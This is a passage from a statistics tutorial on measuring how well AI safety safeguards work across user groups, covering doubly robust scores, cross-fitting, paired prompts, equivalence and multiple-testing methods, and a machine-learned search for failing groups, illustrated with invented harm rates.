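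Suppose half of the long English conversations concern risky topics and half concern mild ones. The safeguard lowers the harm rate from 0.70 to 0.55 on risky topics and from 0.10 to 0.05 on mild ones. The group averages are still 0.40 and 0.30. A model that predicts these four rates correctly reduces the variance to about 0.60 and the standard error to 1.7 points. The company would need 50% more conversations to get the same precision by subtraction.

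Averaging the predicted effects without the correction can mislead, because models often predict worst for the groups where safeguards are most likely to fail. A model trained mainly on English might predict Swahili harm rates of 0.22 without the safeguard and 0.10 with it, when both true rates are 0.20. The predicted effect is then −0.12, although the safeguard does nothing for this group. The correction adds, on average, $(0.20 - 0.10) - (0.20 - 0.22) = 0.12$, which brings the estimate back to zero.

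In *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects*, Kennedy (2023) simulated a similar problem. The true effect was zero everywhere, but outcomes varied with the attribute in a complicated way, and the assignment probability was 0.1 for half of the units and 0.9 for the rest. Subtracting one fitted outcome curve from the other produced effects that did not exist. Regressing either the Horvitz–Thompson transform or the doubly robust score on the attribute worked much better, and the doubly robust estimates had almost 20 times less variance than those from the transform. The improvement will usually be smaller for harm labels, because knowing that a conversation has a 30% chance of turning harmful is not enough to predict whether it will. In the example with risky and mild topics, the variance falls by a factor of only about 2.3.

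### Why the score is called doubly robust

In *Simultaneous Inference for Best Linear Predictor of the Conditional Average Treatment Effect* (2017), Chernozhukov and Semenova trace this kind of score to work by the biostatisticians James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky in 1995. Robins and Rotnitzky's method is most useful when the researcher has to estimate the assignment probabilities, as with patients whose doctors chose their treatment. *Selective Inference in Propensity Score Analysis* (2021) explains that the method is called doubly robust because its estimate approaches the true effect in large samples if either the model of outcomes or the model of assignment probabilities is correct.

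Kennedy's analysis also covers the case where both are somewhat wrong. If the evaluator uses $\hat p$ in place of the true $p$, the average error of the score is

$$\frac{(\hat p - p)(m_1 - h_1)}{\hat p} + \frac{(\hat p - p)(m_0 - h_0)}{1 - \hat p}.$$

Each term multiplies an error in the assignment probability by an error in a prediction, so the term is much smaller than either error when both are small. Suppose a company logs an assignment probability of 0.6 for the long English conversations, but a software bug makes the actual probability 0.5. The Horvitz–Thompson transform then averages −0.25 instead of the correct −0.10. The doubly robust score averages about −0.06 when both predicted harm rates are too high by 0.10.

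In a properly run randomised evaluation $\hat p = p$, so both terms are zero whatever the predictions. The outcome model then makes the estimate more precise but isn't needed to make it valid, so a safeguard evaluator with logged probabilities loses only precision by using a poor model. The choice of model matters much more in studies without random assignment. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) revisits a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online labour market, where the text of each job posting has to account for differences between jobs. Reasonable choices of machine learning method led to substantially different answers.

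### Cross-fitting

The proof assumed that a unit's outcome did not influence the predictions for that unit. This assumption fails if the evaluator trains a model on all 8,000 conversations and then scores the same 8,000. Kennedy calls this "double-dipping" in an earlier review, *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (2022).

A model flexible enough to memorise its training data predicts the actual outcome for the condition each conversation received, so $Y - m_D = 0$ and the correction disappears. Suppose the model still predicts harm rates of 0.22 without the safeguard and 0.10 with it for whichever condition a Swahili conversation did not receive. Conversations with the safeguard then score $0.20 - 0.22 = -0.02$ on average, and those without it score $0.10 - 0.20 = -0.10$. The estimated effect is −0.06, an apparent benefit, although the true effect in this group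 is zero. The scores also vary less than they should, so the standard error is too small.

Cross-fitting prevents this by predicting each unit with a model that did not train on it. With five parts, or folds, it works as follows:

1. Randomly divide the units into five folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train the models for $m_1$ and $m_0$ on the other four.
3. Use these models to predict both harm rates for each unit in the fold set aside, and compute its score.
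4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, so that every unit has one score.

Every unit is used for both training and estimation, but no unit is scored by a model that was trained on it. Statisticians have used versions of this idea for nearly half a century, according to Kennedy's review. Rewordings of one prompt should go in the same fold, because otherwise a model could be trained on some versions and then used to score another that is almost the same.

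The estimate depends somewhat on the random division, as Ahrens and colleagues note, so it is worth repeating the procedure with several divisions to see how much the result changes. When the evaluator assigns exactly half of the units to the safeguard, the other units' assignments also carry a little information about the assignment of the unit left out. This hardly matters with thousands of units, and Abadie and colleagues give a correction that makes the estimated average effect exactly unbiased in small experiments. They checked their method on two experiments in which the same people went through both conditions, so they could compare its estimates with a known effect in realistic data. A safety evaluator could do the same by running stored prompts under both conditions, hiding one outcome for each, and checking whether the scores recover the effect.

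An evaluator can avoid cross-fitting by using a model trained entirely on other data, such as last year's logs. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) proves that the estimate is unbiased when the predictions come from outside the study.

A language model can also read each opening message and predict whether the conversation will turn harmful. Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, developed a method for using such predictions in randomised trials. Poor predictions can add noise to the estimates, so the method gives predictions more weight where they track real outcomes more closely. Predictions become statistically dependent on each other if the prompt includes example cases from the same trial, so the method averages them over many random sets of examples. In a reanalysis of a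 trial of mobile apps for depression, it produced narrower confidence intervals than standard methods and found an effect among Hispanic women that the other methods did not find. Nobody knows the true effect in that subgroup, so the narrower intervals and the paper's simulations are better evidence for the method than the new finding.

### Prompts run under both conditions

When the evaluator runs a stored prompt under both conditions, the score is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, which requires no predictions or assignment probabilities.

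Pairing costs two replies per prompt, so the fair comparison is with spending the same number of replies on twice as many prompts. Let $h_1$ and $h_0$ now be the harm rates of a single prompt, that is, the shares of replies that would be harmful if the evaluator ran it very many times. The randomness in one reply is independent of the randomness in the other, so the two outcomes are related only through the prompt. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows for comparisons between two models, this means that $\mathrm{Cov}(Y(1), Y(0)) = \mathrm{Cov}(h_1, h_0)$. Call this covariance $C$, and let $V_1$ and $V_0$ be the variances of the outcomes with and without the safeguard. With $R$ replies in total, the variance of the estimated effect is

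$$\underbrace{\frac{V_1 + V_0 - 2C}{R/2}}_{R/2 \text{ prompts, both conditions}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{V_1 + V_0}{R/2}}_{R \text{ prompts, one condition each}}.$$

Pairing therefore reduces the variance by $4C/R$, or by a proportion $2C/(V_1+V_0)$.

In Afrasyab's trial of the clinical safety prompt, that proportion was about 37%. Pairing reduces the variance much less when the safeguard is very effective. With an input filter like the one that lowered the share of answered harmful prompts from 73.2% to 2.4%, hardly any prompts could produce harm under both conditions, so pairing could cut the variance by at most 6%.

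In the example with risky and mild topics, pairing gives almost exactly the same variance per reply as doubly robust scores with perfect predictions. Pairing is usually the better choice for stored prompts, because real predictions are imperfect and pairing accounts for everything about a prompt that makes it dangerous, including features no one recorded.

### Sampling several replies

The evaluator can also sample $K$ replies to each prompt under each condition and take the difference between the two average outcomes as the score. For $N$ prompts, the variance of the estimated effect is then

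$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(h_1 - h_0) + \frac{E[h_1(1-h_1)] + E[h_0(1-h_0)]}{K}\right).$$

Collecting more replies per prompt reduces the variation due to randomness in the replies, but not the variation due to real differences in the effect between prompts. In Miller's invented example with 198 questions, going from one reply per model to ten for each question lowers the smallest difference the test would reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

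*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both parts for many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the typical standard error of the difference between two models was 6 points without pairing or repeated replies. Either technique alone reduced it to 4 points, and both together to between 1 and 2. Randomness in the replies was usually the larger part. But all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and refusals may be more or less predictable than code.

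With a fixed budget, new prompts are better than repeated replies. For $R$ replies in total there are $R/(2K)$ prompts, so the variance becomes

$$\frac{2}{R}\left(K\,\mathrm{Var}(h_1-h_0) + E[h_1(1-h_1)] + E[h_0(1-h_0)]\right),$$

which is smallest at $K = 1$. The difference can be slight. In the example with risky and mild topics, 20,000 replies give a standard error of 0.57 points with 1,000 prompts and ten replies per condition, and 0.55 points with 10,000 prompts and one reply per condition. Repeating makes sense when prompts are scarce, for instance because experts have to write them.

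Each prompt gets one score, however many replies the evaluator samples. Counting every reply as a separate unit would usually make the standard error too small. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases to calculate its error bars.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature (which controls how varied its replies are) to zero. Doing so changes the model's behaviour, so the evaluator would be testing a system that users may never encounter. It can also turn a prompt with a 60% harm rate into one that always produces harm. This increases the differences between prompts, which repeated sampling cannot reduce.

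### When the full score is still needed

An evaluator cannot run the same live conversation both with and without the safeguard, so a trial with real users needs the doubly robust score, or at least a comparison of harm rates.

The doubly robust score is particularly helpful when assignment probabilities are uneven. If 90% of the long English conversations get the safeguard, each harmful conversation without it has a Horvitz–Thompson value of −10, and the standard error for 2,000 conversations is 4.6 points. Doubly robust scores with correct group harm rates reduce this to 3.6 points. An even split would give 2.1 points, so the predictions recover only part of the precision lost to the uneven design.

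Assignment probabilities can also change during the trial. A company might raise the share of conversations that get the safeguard from 10% to 50% in the same week that a new jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) raises the harm rate. Pooling the weeks would be misleading, just as pooling groups with different probabilities is, so each score has to use the probability that applied when the company assigned that conversation.

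Missing outcomes require one more weight. Human experts may have time to label only some of the replies. Let $L$ be 1 if an expert labelled the unit's outcome and 0 if not, and let $s$ be the probability of a label. Chernozhukov and Semenova give a score for this case, which we can write as

$$S = m_1 - m_0 + \frac{L}{s}\cdot\frac{D-p}{p(1-p)}\,(Y - m_D).$$

An unlabelled unit's score is just its predicted effect, while a labelled unit's score includes a larger correction. If experts label a random 20% of long English conversations, an unlabelled conversation scores −0.10 and a labelled harmful conversation with the safeguard scores 6.90. The average is still −0.10 because the evaluator chose $s$ and therefore knows it. Experts can also label suspicious replies more often, provided every reply has some chance of being labelled and the evaluator logs that chance.

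Missing outcomes are harder to handle when nobody chose which ones would be missing. Frauen and colleagues mention that annotators may be less likely to rate long or difficult examples. The evaluator then has to estimate $s$ and assume that, among units with the same attributes and condition, whether a label is missing is unrelated to whether the outcome was harmful. That assumption may be reasonable if annotators skip long conversations and the attributes include the conversation's length before the safeguard acted. It is much less reasonable if the outcome comes from a follow-up survey and the people a chatbot harmed are the ones who stop replying.

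## Testing groups named in advance

Suppose the company in the invented example named its four groups before the trial and now has a doubly robust score for each of the 8,000 conversations. It could average the scores in each group. A regression of the scores on attributes gives the same four averages, and also works when attributes overlap, as language and topic do, or vary continuously, as account age does.

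### Regressing the scores on attributes

Semenova and Chernozhukov (2017), in *Debiased Machine Learning of Conditional Average Treatment Effects and Other Causal Functions*, set out the method. The evaluator picks a short list of attributes and writes it as a vector $A$, whose first entry is a constant. Ordinary least squares then finds the coefficients $\beta$ that bring $A'\beta$ as close as possible to the score $S$:

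$$\beta = E[AA']^{-1}E[AS] = E[AA']^{-1}E[A\,\tau(X)].$$

The second equality holds because the scores of units with attributes $X$ average $\tau(X)$, the true conditional effect. Apart from chance error, regressing the scores therefore gives the same line as regressing the true conditional effects, which nobody can observe. If the true effects don't lie on a line, the regression estimates the straight line that fits them best. The function *best_linear_projection* in grf-labs' free R package runs this regression.

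The table shows the result for the example, with short English requests as the reference group. For simplicity, the observed harm rates equal the true ones.

| Group | Coefficient | Standard error | Group's own effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English requests (constant) | −0.25 | 0.016 | −0.25 | 0.016 |
| Long English conversations | +0.15 | 0.027 | −0.10 | 0.021 |
| Swahili conversations | +0.25 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.018 |
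| English medical questions | +0.29 | 0.019 | +0.04 | 0.011 |

All the coefficients are highly significant, but this only means that each group differs from the reference group. The safety prompt still protects long English conversations, though less than short requests. Likewise, a coefficient near zero doesn't mean that the prompt protects a group. If the company had made Swahili the reference group, another language with no protection would have a coefficient of zero.

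A group's own effect is its coefficient plus the constant, so for Swahili it is −0.25 + 0.25 = 0. The standard error of this sum depends on the covariance of the two estimates, which is negative here. Ignoring the covariance would give a standard error of 0.031 for long English conversations instead of 0.021. It is easier to drop the constant and give every group its own indicator (1 for units in the group and 0 for the rest). The coefficients are then the group effects, as Semenova and Chernozhukov point out.

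The standard errors should also allow the variance of the scores to differ between groups. *Robust and Agnostic Learning of Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) recommends robust standard errors for projections for this reason, and the R function uses them by default. In the example, the variance is about four times as large for long English conversations as for medical questions. Ordinary standard errors, which assume a common variance, would be about 0.017 for every group. They would raise the p-value for medical questions from 0.0002 to 0.018 and make the effect in long conversations look more certain than it is. Related units, such as several conversations with one user, need a further adjustment.

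The company randomised the safety prompt but not the language. Swahili speakers may ask about different topics, and the topics may explain why the prompt fails. *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (2025), which projects the effects of shopping coupons onto customers' characteristics, allows a coefficient to be read causally only if no unobserved characteristic that changes the effect is correlated with the characteristic in question. This is a strong assumption to make about language. The company can find out that the prompt fails in Swahili conversations without this assumption, but needs it to conclude that a translation would fix the problem.

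### When a straight line misses the failing group

Suppose a different safeguard has these effects, and the four kinds of conversation are equally common:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.20 | 0 |
| Swahili | 0 | −0.20 |

The average effect is −0.10 in both English and Swahili, and for both short and long conversations. A regression on language and length therefore gives a constant of −0.10 and two coefficients of zero. The company would conclude that the safeguard works equally well everywhere, although it does nothing for half the conversations.

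Collecting more data would not help. With a million conversations, the company would have a very precise estimate of −0.10, which is wrong for every cell of the table. Semenova and Chernozhukov's standard errors remain valid for the best-fitting line because they include the gap between the line and the true effects as part of the error. In an earlier draft, Chernozhukov and Semenova explicitly allow for a gap that never shrinks.

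Adding an indicator for conversations that are both long and in Swahili solves the problem. The constant becomes −0.20, the coefficients for Swahili and for length become +0.20 each, and the new coefficient is −0.40, which together reproduce all four effects. But ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, which leaves about eight conversations for each in a trial of 8,000, so the evaluator can name only the few combinations they have some reason to suspect.

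A line can also wrongly predict that a safeguard increases harm in some group. Suppose a safeguard's effect is −0.30 for new conversations, −0.10 at 10 turns, and zero at 20 and 30 turns, with equal numbers of each. The best-fitting line rises by 0.01 per turn and predicts an effect of +0.05 at 30 turns. An evaluator who trusted the line would report that the safeguard increases harm in long conversations, when it actually has no effect on them.

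The opposite problem could have arisen in the data that Athey and Wager (2019) analysed in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*. The data were simulated from a trial of a lesson teaching high school students that intelligence can grow. The organisers of the exercise named two hypotheses beforehand: that the lesson helped most in middle-achieving schools, or that it helped less as achievement rose. A slope can detect a steady decline, but it can be zero if the benefit peaks in the middle. Splitting the schools into thirds by achievement would distinguish the two patterns. In safeguard trials too, dividing a continuous attribute into a few groups beforehand is safer than relying on a slope.

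### Deciding that a safeguard does nothing

The estimated effect in Swahili is zero, but the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the safeguard fails there. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) warns that researchers often make this mistake. If the trial had only 50 Swahili conversations in each condition and the safety prompt halved the harm rate from 0.20 to 0.10, a typical 95% interval for the effect would run from −0.24 to +0.04. The result would not be significant, and the company might discard a safeguard that prevents half of the harm.

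Comparing significance between groups is no better, because, as *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* notes, a significant effect in one set of patients and a non-significant one in another does not show that the effects differ. Testing the coefficient in the projection assesses that difference directly.

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can confirm that an effect is exactly zero without measuring the whole population. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, show that the standard approach, a likelihood ratio test, therefore can never support the claim that a treatment has an effect in one group and none in another. The test measures how far the estimates lie from the nearest pair of effects that contradicts the claim. Because an estimate is practically never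 exactly zero, the estimates themselves form such a pair, and the distance is zero.

Hudson and Shojaie instead test whether the larger effect is at least some multiple of the smaller. In the example, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the effect in short English requests to the effect in Swahili has a lower limit of seven. The test is useful when the effects have no natural unit. For a safeguard it can mislead, because an effect one-seventh the size of a large one may still be worthwhile.

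An equivalence test checks whether the effect is too small to matter, which is a more practical question. The evaluator chooses a margin $m$, the smallest effect that would matter, and runs two one-sided tests. One is for ruling out effects of $-m$ or below, and the other is for ruling out effects of $m$ or above. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the effect lies between $-m$ and $m$. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

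For Swahili, the 90% interval is $0 \pm 1.645 \times 0.018$, or −0.029 to 0.029. This is narrow enough to rule out an effect of 0.05 in either direction, but not one of 0.02. The company could also report the smallest margin that its data support, here 0.029, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. Readers who think 29 harmful conversations per thousand is too many to ignore can then see that the question remains open. If the company only wants to know whether Swahili speakers get useful protection, it needs only the lower end of the interval.

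Results for real safeguards can be much less conclusive. In Afrasyab's trial, the clinical safety prompt had no significant effect in the cases with full information, and the published interval implies that the smallest margin the data support there is about 14 points.

### Choosing the margin

An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can nearly always choose one that gives the desired result. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

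The margin should depend on how much harm is at stake. A margin of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, is a quarter of the harm rate in Swahili conversations. If the company handles 100,000 of these conversations a month, it would be treating up to 5,000 prevented harms a month as negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points to test whether models do equally well in both languages. That may be reasonable for puzzles, where the margin matches the width of the difficulty levels, but it would be far too wide for most safeguards.

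With enough data, an effect can be both significant and inside the margin. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, software that organises its work into steps or divides it among several model calls. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the pooled score by 0.8 points, which was significantly different from zero but within the preregistered margin of 2 points. These two scaffolds probably do lower the score, but by an amount that Gringras had decided beforehand was too small to matter.

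Isager and Fitzgerald, in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, recommend testing for a meaningful fall, a near-zero effect and a meaningful rise together. The true effect can lie in only one of these ranges, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for running three tests. The evaluator calls the result near zero if the effect's 90% interval is inside the margin, meaningful if its 95% interval is entirely outside, and undecided otherwise.

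| Group | 90% interval | 95% interval | Margin 0.02 | Margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English requests | −0.276 to −0.224 | −0.281 to −0.219 | Protects | Protects |
| Long English conversations | −0.135 to −0.065 | −0.142 to −0.058 | Protects | Protects |
| Swahili conversations | −0.029 to 0.029 | −0.035 to 0.035 | Undecided | Near zero |
| English medical questions | 0.023 to 0.057 | 0.019 to 0.061 | Undecided | Undecided |

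The safety prompt clearly increases harm on medical questions, but the increase could be anywhere from slightly below 2 points to slightly above 5. For reversals, comparing the effect with zero makes more sense, because a safeguard that adds even a little harm needs attention.

### How many conversations a group needs

If a group's harm rate is 0.20 with or without the safeguard, and each condition has $n$ conversations, the standard error of the effect is $\sqrt{0.32/n}$. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.02 requires about 3,070 conversations per condition, three times as many as the company has in Swahili.

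Even that is too few for an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02. The 90% interval would be about 0.017 wide on each side, so the test would succeed only if the estimate happened to fall within 0.003 of zero. The chance of that is about 25% when the true effect is zero. For an 80% chance, the company needs

$$n = 0.32\left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{m}\right)^2,$$

which is about 6,850 conversations per condition for a margin of 0.02 and 1,100 for a margin of 0.05. Halving the margin quadruples the cost.

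Singh gives a similar formula for two models that answer the same questions, but uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. The smaller value would be right if only one of the two one-sided tests could fail. When the true difference is zero, either test can fail, so the chance that both succeed is 60% instead of the stated 80%. For MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points typically requires 2,164 questions. The corrected figure is about 3,000.

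Singh's main point is still correct. When the same items go through both conditions, the required sample size depends on how often the outcome changes between them, not on the harm rate. If the label changes for only 10% of stored Swahili prompts, the company needs about 2,140 prompts for a margin of 0.02, each run twice, which makes 4,280 replies instead of 13,700.

Rare groups are the main difficulty in live traffic. If 2% of conversations are in Swahili, the company would have to sample about 307,000 conversations at random to get 3,070 Swahili ones per condition. It would need far fewer if it decided in advance to sample Swahili conversations more heavily. It would then have to weight the overall average to restore the true mix of traffic, but it could estimate the effect within Swahili without those weights.

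Detecting that a safeguard's effect is reversed in a group can take fewer conversations than confirming that it has no effect there. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.04 to 0.08 on medical questions, the company needs about 550 conversations per condition, or 780 if it corrects for testing four groups. Detecting a rise from 0.04 to 0.05 would take about 6,700 per condition, even without the correction.

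### Correcting for several groups

The effect on medical questions is 3.8 standard errors above zero, with a two-sided p-value of 0.00016. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With four groups, the corrected p-value is 0.0006, so the reversal is still clearly significant. If the company also tested wrongful refusals in each group, it would have eight tests and a corrected p-value of 0.0013. The equivalence tests need the same correction, which gives a p-value of about 0.01 for Swahili with a margin of 0.05.

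Holm's method is a little less strict but controls the chance of any false positive just as well. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. *NOLLI* uses this method to correct its equivalence tests for 12 models.

Semenova and Chernozhukov instead widen all the confidence intervals together so that, with 95% probability, every interval contains its true value. They simulate many sets of chance errors from the estimated covariances and record the size of the largest error in each set. In the example, the intervals extend about 2.49 standard errors on each side, compared with 2.50 for Bonferroni. The gain is bigger when groups overlap, because their errors then tend to move together.

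An evaluator usually wants to know the sign of each effect, and can get it wrong even after correctly concluding that the effect is not zero. Heller and Solari (2023), in *Simultaneous directional inference*, explain that Holm's method controls both false findings of an effect and errors about its sign if the estimates are independent and approximately normal. If the company only needs to sort groups into "protected" and "not protected", without separating zero effects from reversals, it can use thresholds almost twice as lenient.

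These methods limit the chance of making even one false claim. With hundreds of groups, that can make it very hard to find anything. Imai describes an alternative, controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of claims that are false. At a rate of 10%, a company that flags 20 languages as failing should expect about two to be false alarms. That is acceptable for choosing which languages to test again, but not for announcing that the safeguard fails in a particular one.

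Corrections for multiple testing reduce false positives but don't eliminate them. The worked example in grf-labs' documentation uses artificial data in which the treatment effect depends on only one of two attributes. The other attribute still gets a coefficient of 0.257 with a p-value of 0.009, presumably by chance. Doubling that p-value to correct for two tests gives 0.018, so a user who didn't know how the data were made would still believe that the attribute changes the effect. If a reversal in one group will decide whether a safeguard ships, the trial is worth repeating in that group.

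### Testing for effects of opposite sign

One of Gringras's scaffolds splits a task into parts and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the scaffold lowered measured safety by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

Statisticians call this a qualitative interaction, and the most common test for it comes from a 1985 paper by Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon. The null hypothesis is that no two groups have effects of opposite sign. The test divides each group's estimated effect by its standard error and squares the result. It then adds up these squares separately for the groups with positive estimates and for those with negative ones. The test statistic $Q$ is the smaller sum, so it is large only when there is strong evidence of both positive and negative effects.

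In the example, medical questions are the only group with a positive estimate and contribute $(0.04/0.0106)^2 = 14.3$. The two English groups with negative estimates add up to about 265. So $Q = 14.3$. For $G$ groups, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a statistical program, gives the p-value as

$$\sum_{h=1}^{G-1} P(\chi^2_h > Q)\binom{G-1}{h}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{G-1},$$

where $\chi^2_h$ is a chi-squared variable with $h$ degrees of freedom. The formula covers the hardest case for the null hypothesis, in which one group has a very large effect and the rest have none. Each of the others is then equally likely to have a positive or a negative estimate, like a coin flip. In the example the p-value is 0.0007, which is strong evidence that the safety prompt helps some groups and harms others.

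With only two groups, the test requires the estimates to have opposite signs and each to be significant in a one-sided test. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, explain that the evaluator needs no correction for testing both sides, because a false claim of opposite signs requires both tests to reject. The usual version assumes that the estimates are independent. If the groups share users or conversations, the critical values change, and *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (2024) cites published tables for two correlated estimates.

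*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that the test often misses real reversals. With 100 medical questions per condition instead of 1,000, the estimate of +0.04 would be only 1.2 standard errors above zero. Including many groups that the safeguard protects also makes a reversal in another group harder to detect, because the correction counts every group.

Zhao and colleagues found a way to reduce this problem. Suppose a company tests 100 languages for reversals and gets p-values of 0.001 in two of them and close to 1 in the other 98, where the safeguard plainly works. Bonferroni's correction gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so there is no significant evidence of any reversal. Their method keeps only the p-values below a threshold fixed in advance, say 0.5, and divides them by that threshold to account for the selection. The two remaining p-values become 0.002, and correcting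 for two tests gives 0.004. The method requires independent estimates, but it suits safeguards well because most groups in a typical trial will probably benefit. The choice of test can also matter. Heller and Solari report that Gail and Simon's own data give a p-value of 0.088 with the original test and 0.040 with a newer one.

A significant Gail–Simon result shows that a reversal exists but does not identify the groups involved. If the company named medical questions in advance as a possible problem, the corrected test for that group is more informative. The Gail–Simon test is more useful for deciding whether any single setting can be right for all users.

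### Groups with little harm to begin with

Suppose a safeguard lowers the harm rate in some group from 0.01 to 0.002. The effect is −0.008, and with 1,000 conversations per condition the 90% interval runs from about −0.014 to −0.002. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 would classify the effect as near zero, although the safeguard removed 80% of the harm.

This is the floor problem that limited Grok's improvement in Afrasyab's trial. In a group that starts at 0.01, even a perfect safeguard has an effect of only −0.01, so with a margin of 0.02, every possible safeguard would count as useless. Gringras's 2-point margin has a milder version of this problem. Two points is 3% of failures on the sycophancy test, where models fail about 66% of the time, but would be a fifth of failures for a model that scores 90% on a bias test.

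One solution is to set the margin as a share of the harm rate without the safeguard. If the share is a quarter, the margin is 0.05 in Swahili, where the harm rate is 0.20, and 0.0025 in a group with a rate of 0.01. Testing against the smaller margin would require about 27,000 conversations per condition, so a company often won't be able to tell whether a safeguard works in a low-risk group. Stored prompts chosen to provoke harm can help, because they raise the harm rate, but the safeguard may work differently on them than on ordinary requests.

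*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* notes that, for yes-or-no outcomes, whether groups appear to differ also depends on the scale used to measure the effects. If a safeguard halves harm in two groups, from 0.40 to 0.20 and from 0.04 to 0.02, the absolute effects differ by 18 percentage points but the relative effects are the same. A projection of the scores on group membership would give a large coefficient, but it would be a mistake to have engineers investigate why the safeguard "fails" in the second group.

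Absolute effects are the right measure for deciding whether to deploy a safeguard, because the company has to weigh the number of harms prevented against wrongful refusals and other drawbacks. They also show where extra work would prevent the most harm. Relative effects are better for judging whether the safeguard works at all in a low-risk group. They may also carry over better to a population with a different harm rate, although that needs checking. If the harm is severe, such as help with making a weapon, a change of 8 per thousand is important on either scale, and the margin should be much smaller than 0.02.

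Relative effects become unreliable when there are few harmful outcomes. The fall from 0.01 to 0.002 reflects only ten harmful conversations without the safeguard and two with it, so the 95% interval for the relative reduction runs from about 9% to 96%. If no conversation is harmful without the safeguard, the ratio is undefined.

The doubly robust scores estimate differences, so they cannot give a ratio by themselves. To get a ratio, the evaluator has to estimate the two harm rates separately, by averaging $m_1 + D(Y - m_1)/p$ for the rate with the safeguard and $m_0 + (1-D)(Y - m_0)/(1-p)$ for the rate without it. Publishing both rates for every group, with the number of harmful outcomes used to estimate each, lets readers calculate whichever effect they need.

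## Searching for failing groups with a machine-learned ranking

A regression on named attributes finds only the failures that someone thought to look for. If the company in the invented example had never separated medical questions from other English requests, it would not have noticed that its safety prompt doubled the harm rate there. Chernozhukov and colleagues use a machine learning model to search for failing groups in one part of the data, then test the results on another part. The tests do not assume that the model's predictions are right, so a poor model makes failing groups harder to find but doesn't produce extra false alarms.

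### The procedure

1. Randomly divide the units into a training part and a test part, keeping related units, such as rewordings of one prompt, together. Chernozhukov and colleagues put two-thirds of their data in the training part.
2. On the training part, train a model that predicts the safeguard's effect from a unit's attributes. This is the effect ranking, $r(x)$. Train another model to predict the harm rate without the safeguard, $m_0(x)$, which will reduce noise later.
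3. Apply both models, unchanged, to every unit in the test part.
4. On the test part, estimate how the true effects rise or fall with the ranking (the BLP test).
5. Cut the ranking into slices, such as fifths, and estimate the safeguard's effect in each (the sorted group effects, or GATES).
6. Compare the attributes of the units at the two ends of the ranking.
7. Repeat everything with many random divisions and report the median results. Chernozhukov and colleagues use 250.

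The model's predictions are not guaranteed to be close to the true effects, so they are not enough on their own to identify the failing groups. If the number of attributes grows even as slowly as the logarithm of the sample size, no method is sure to converge on the true conditional effects without further assumptions. For 8,000 conversations that logarithm is about 9, and a chat log can easily contain more attributes than that. The procedure therefore only tests whether the ranking is related to the true effects and estimates the average effect in each slice.

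### The best linear predictor test

Let $\tau(X)$ be the true conditional effect. The test estimates the slope of the line that best predicts $\tau(X)$ from the ranking:

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau(X), r(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(r(X))}.$$

Nobody observes $\tau(X)$, but a weighted regression on the test part gives the same slope:

$$Y = \alpha' W + \beta_1 (D - p) + \beta_2 (D - p)(r - \bar r) + \varepsilon.$$

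Here $\bar r$ is the average of the ranking, and each unit has weight $1/[p(1-p)]$. $W$ contains a constant, the predicted harm rate $m_0$, the assignment probability $p$ and the product $p\,r$. These terms only reduce noise. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the average safeguard effect and $\beta_2$ is the slope.

An evaluator who has cross-fitted doubly robust scores can regress them on the ranking instead.

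A slope of 0 means that the ranking has no linear relationship with the safeguard's true effect, either because the effect is the same for everyone or because the model failed to learn how it varies. A slope significantly above 0 means that the effect varies and the ranking captures some of the variation. A slope of 1 means that a 10-point difference in the ranking corresponds, on average, to a 10-point difference in the true effect. A negative slope means that the ranking tends to be backwards.

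Suppose the ranking doubles every true effect in the invented example, so that it predicts −0.50 for short English requests, −0.20 for long English conversations, 0 for Swahili and +0.08 for medical questions. Then $r = 2\tau$, and

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau, 2\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(2\tau)} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(\tau)} = 0.5.$$

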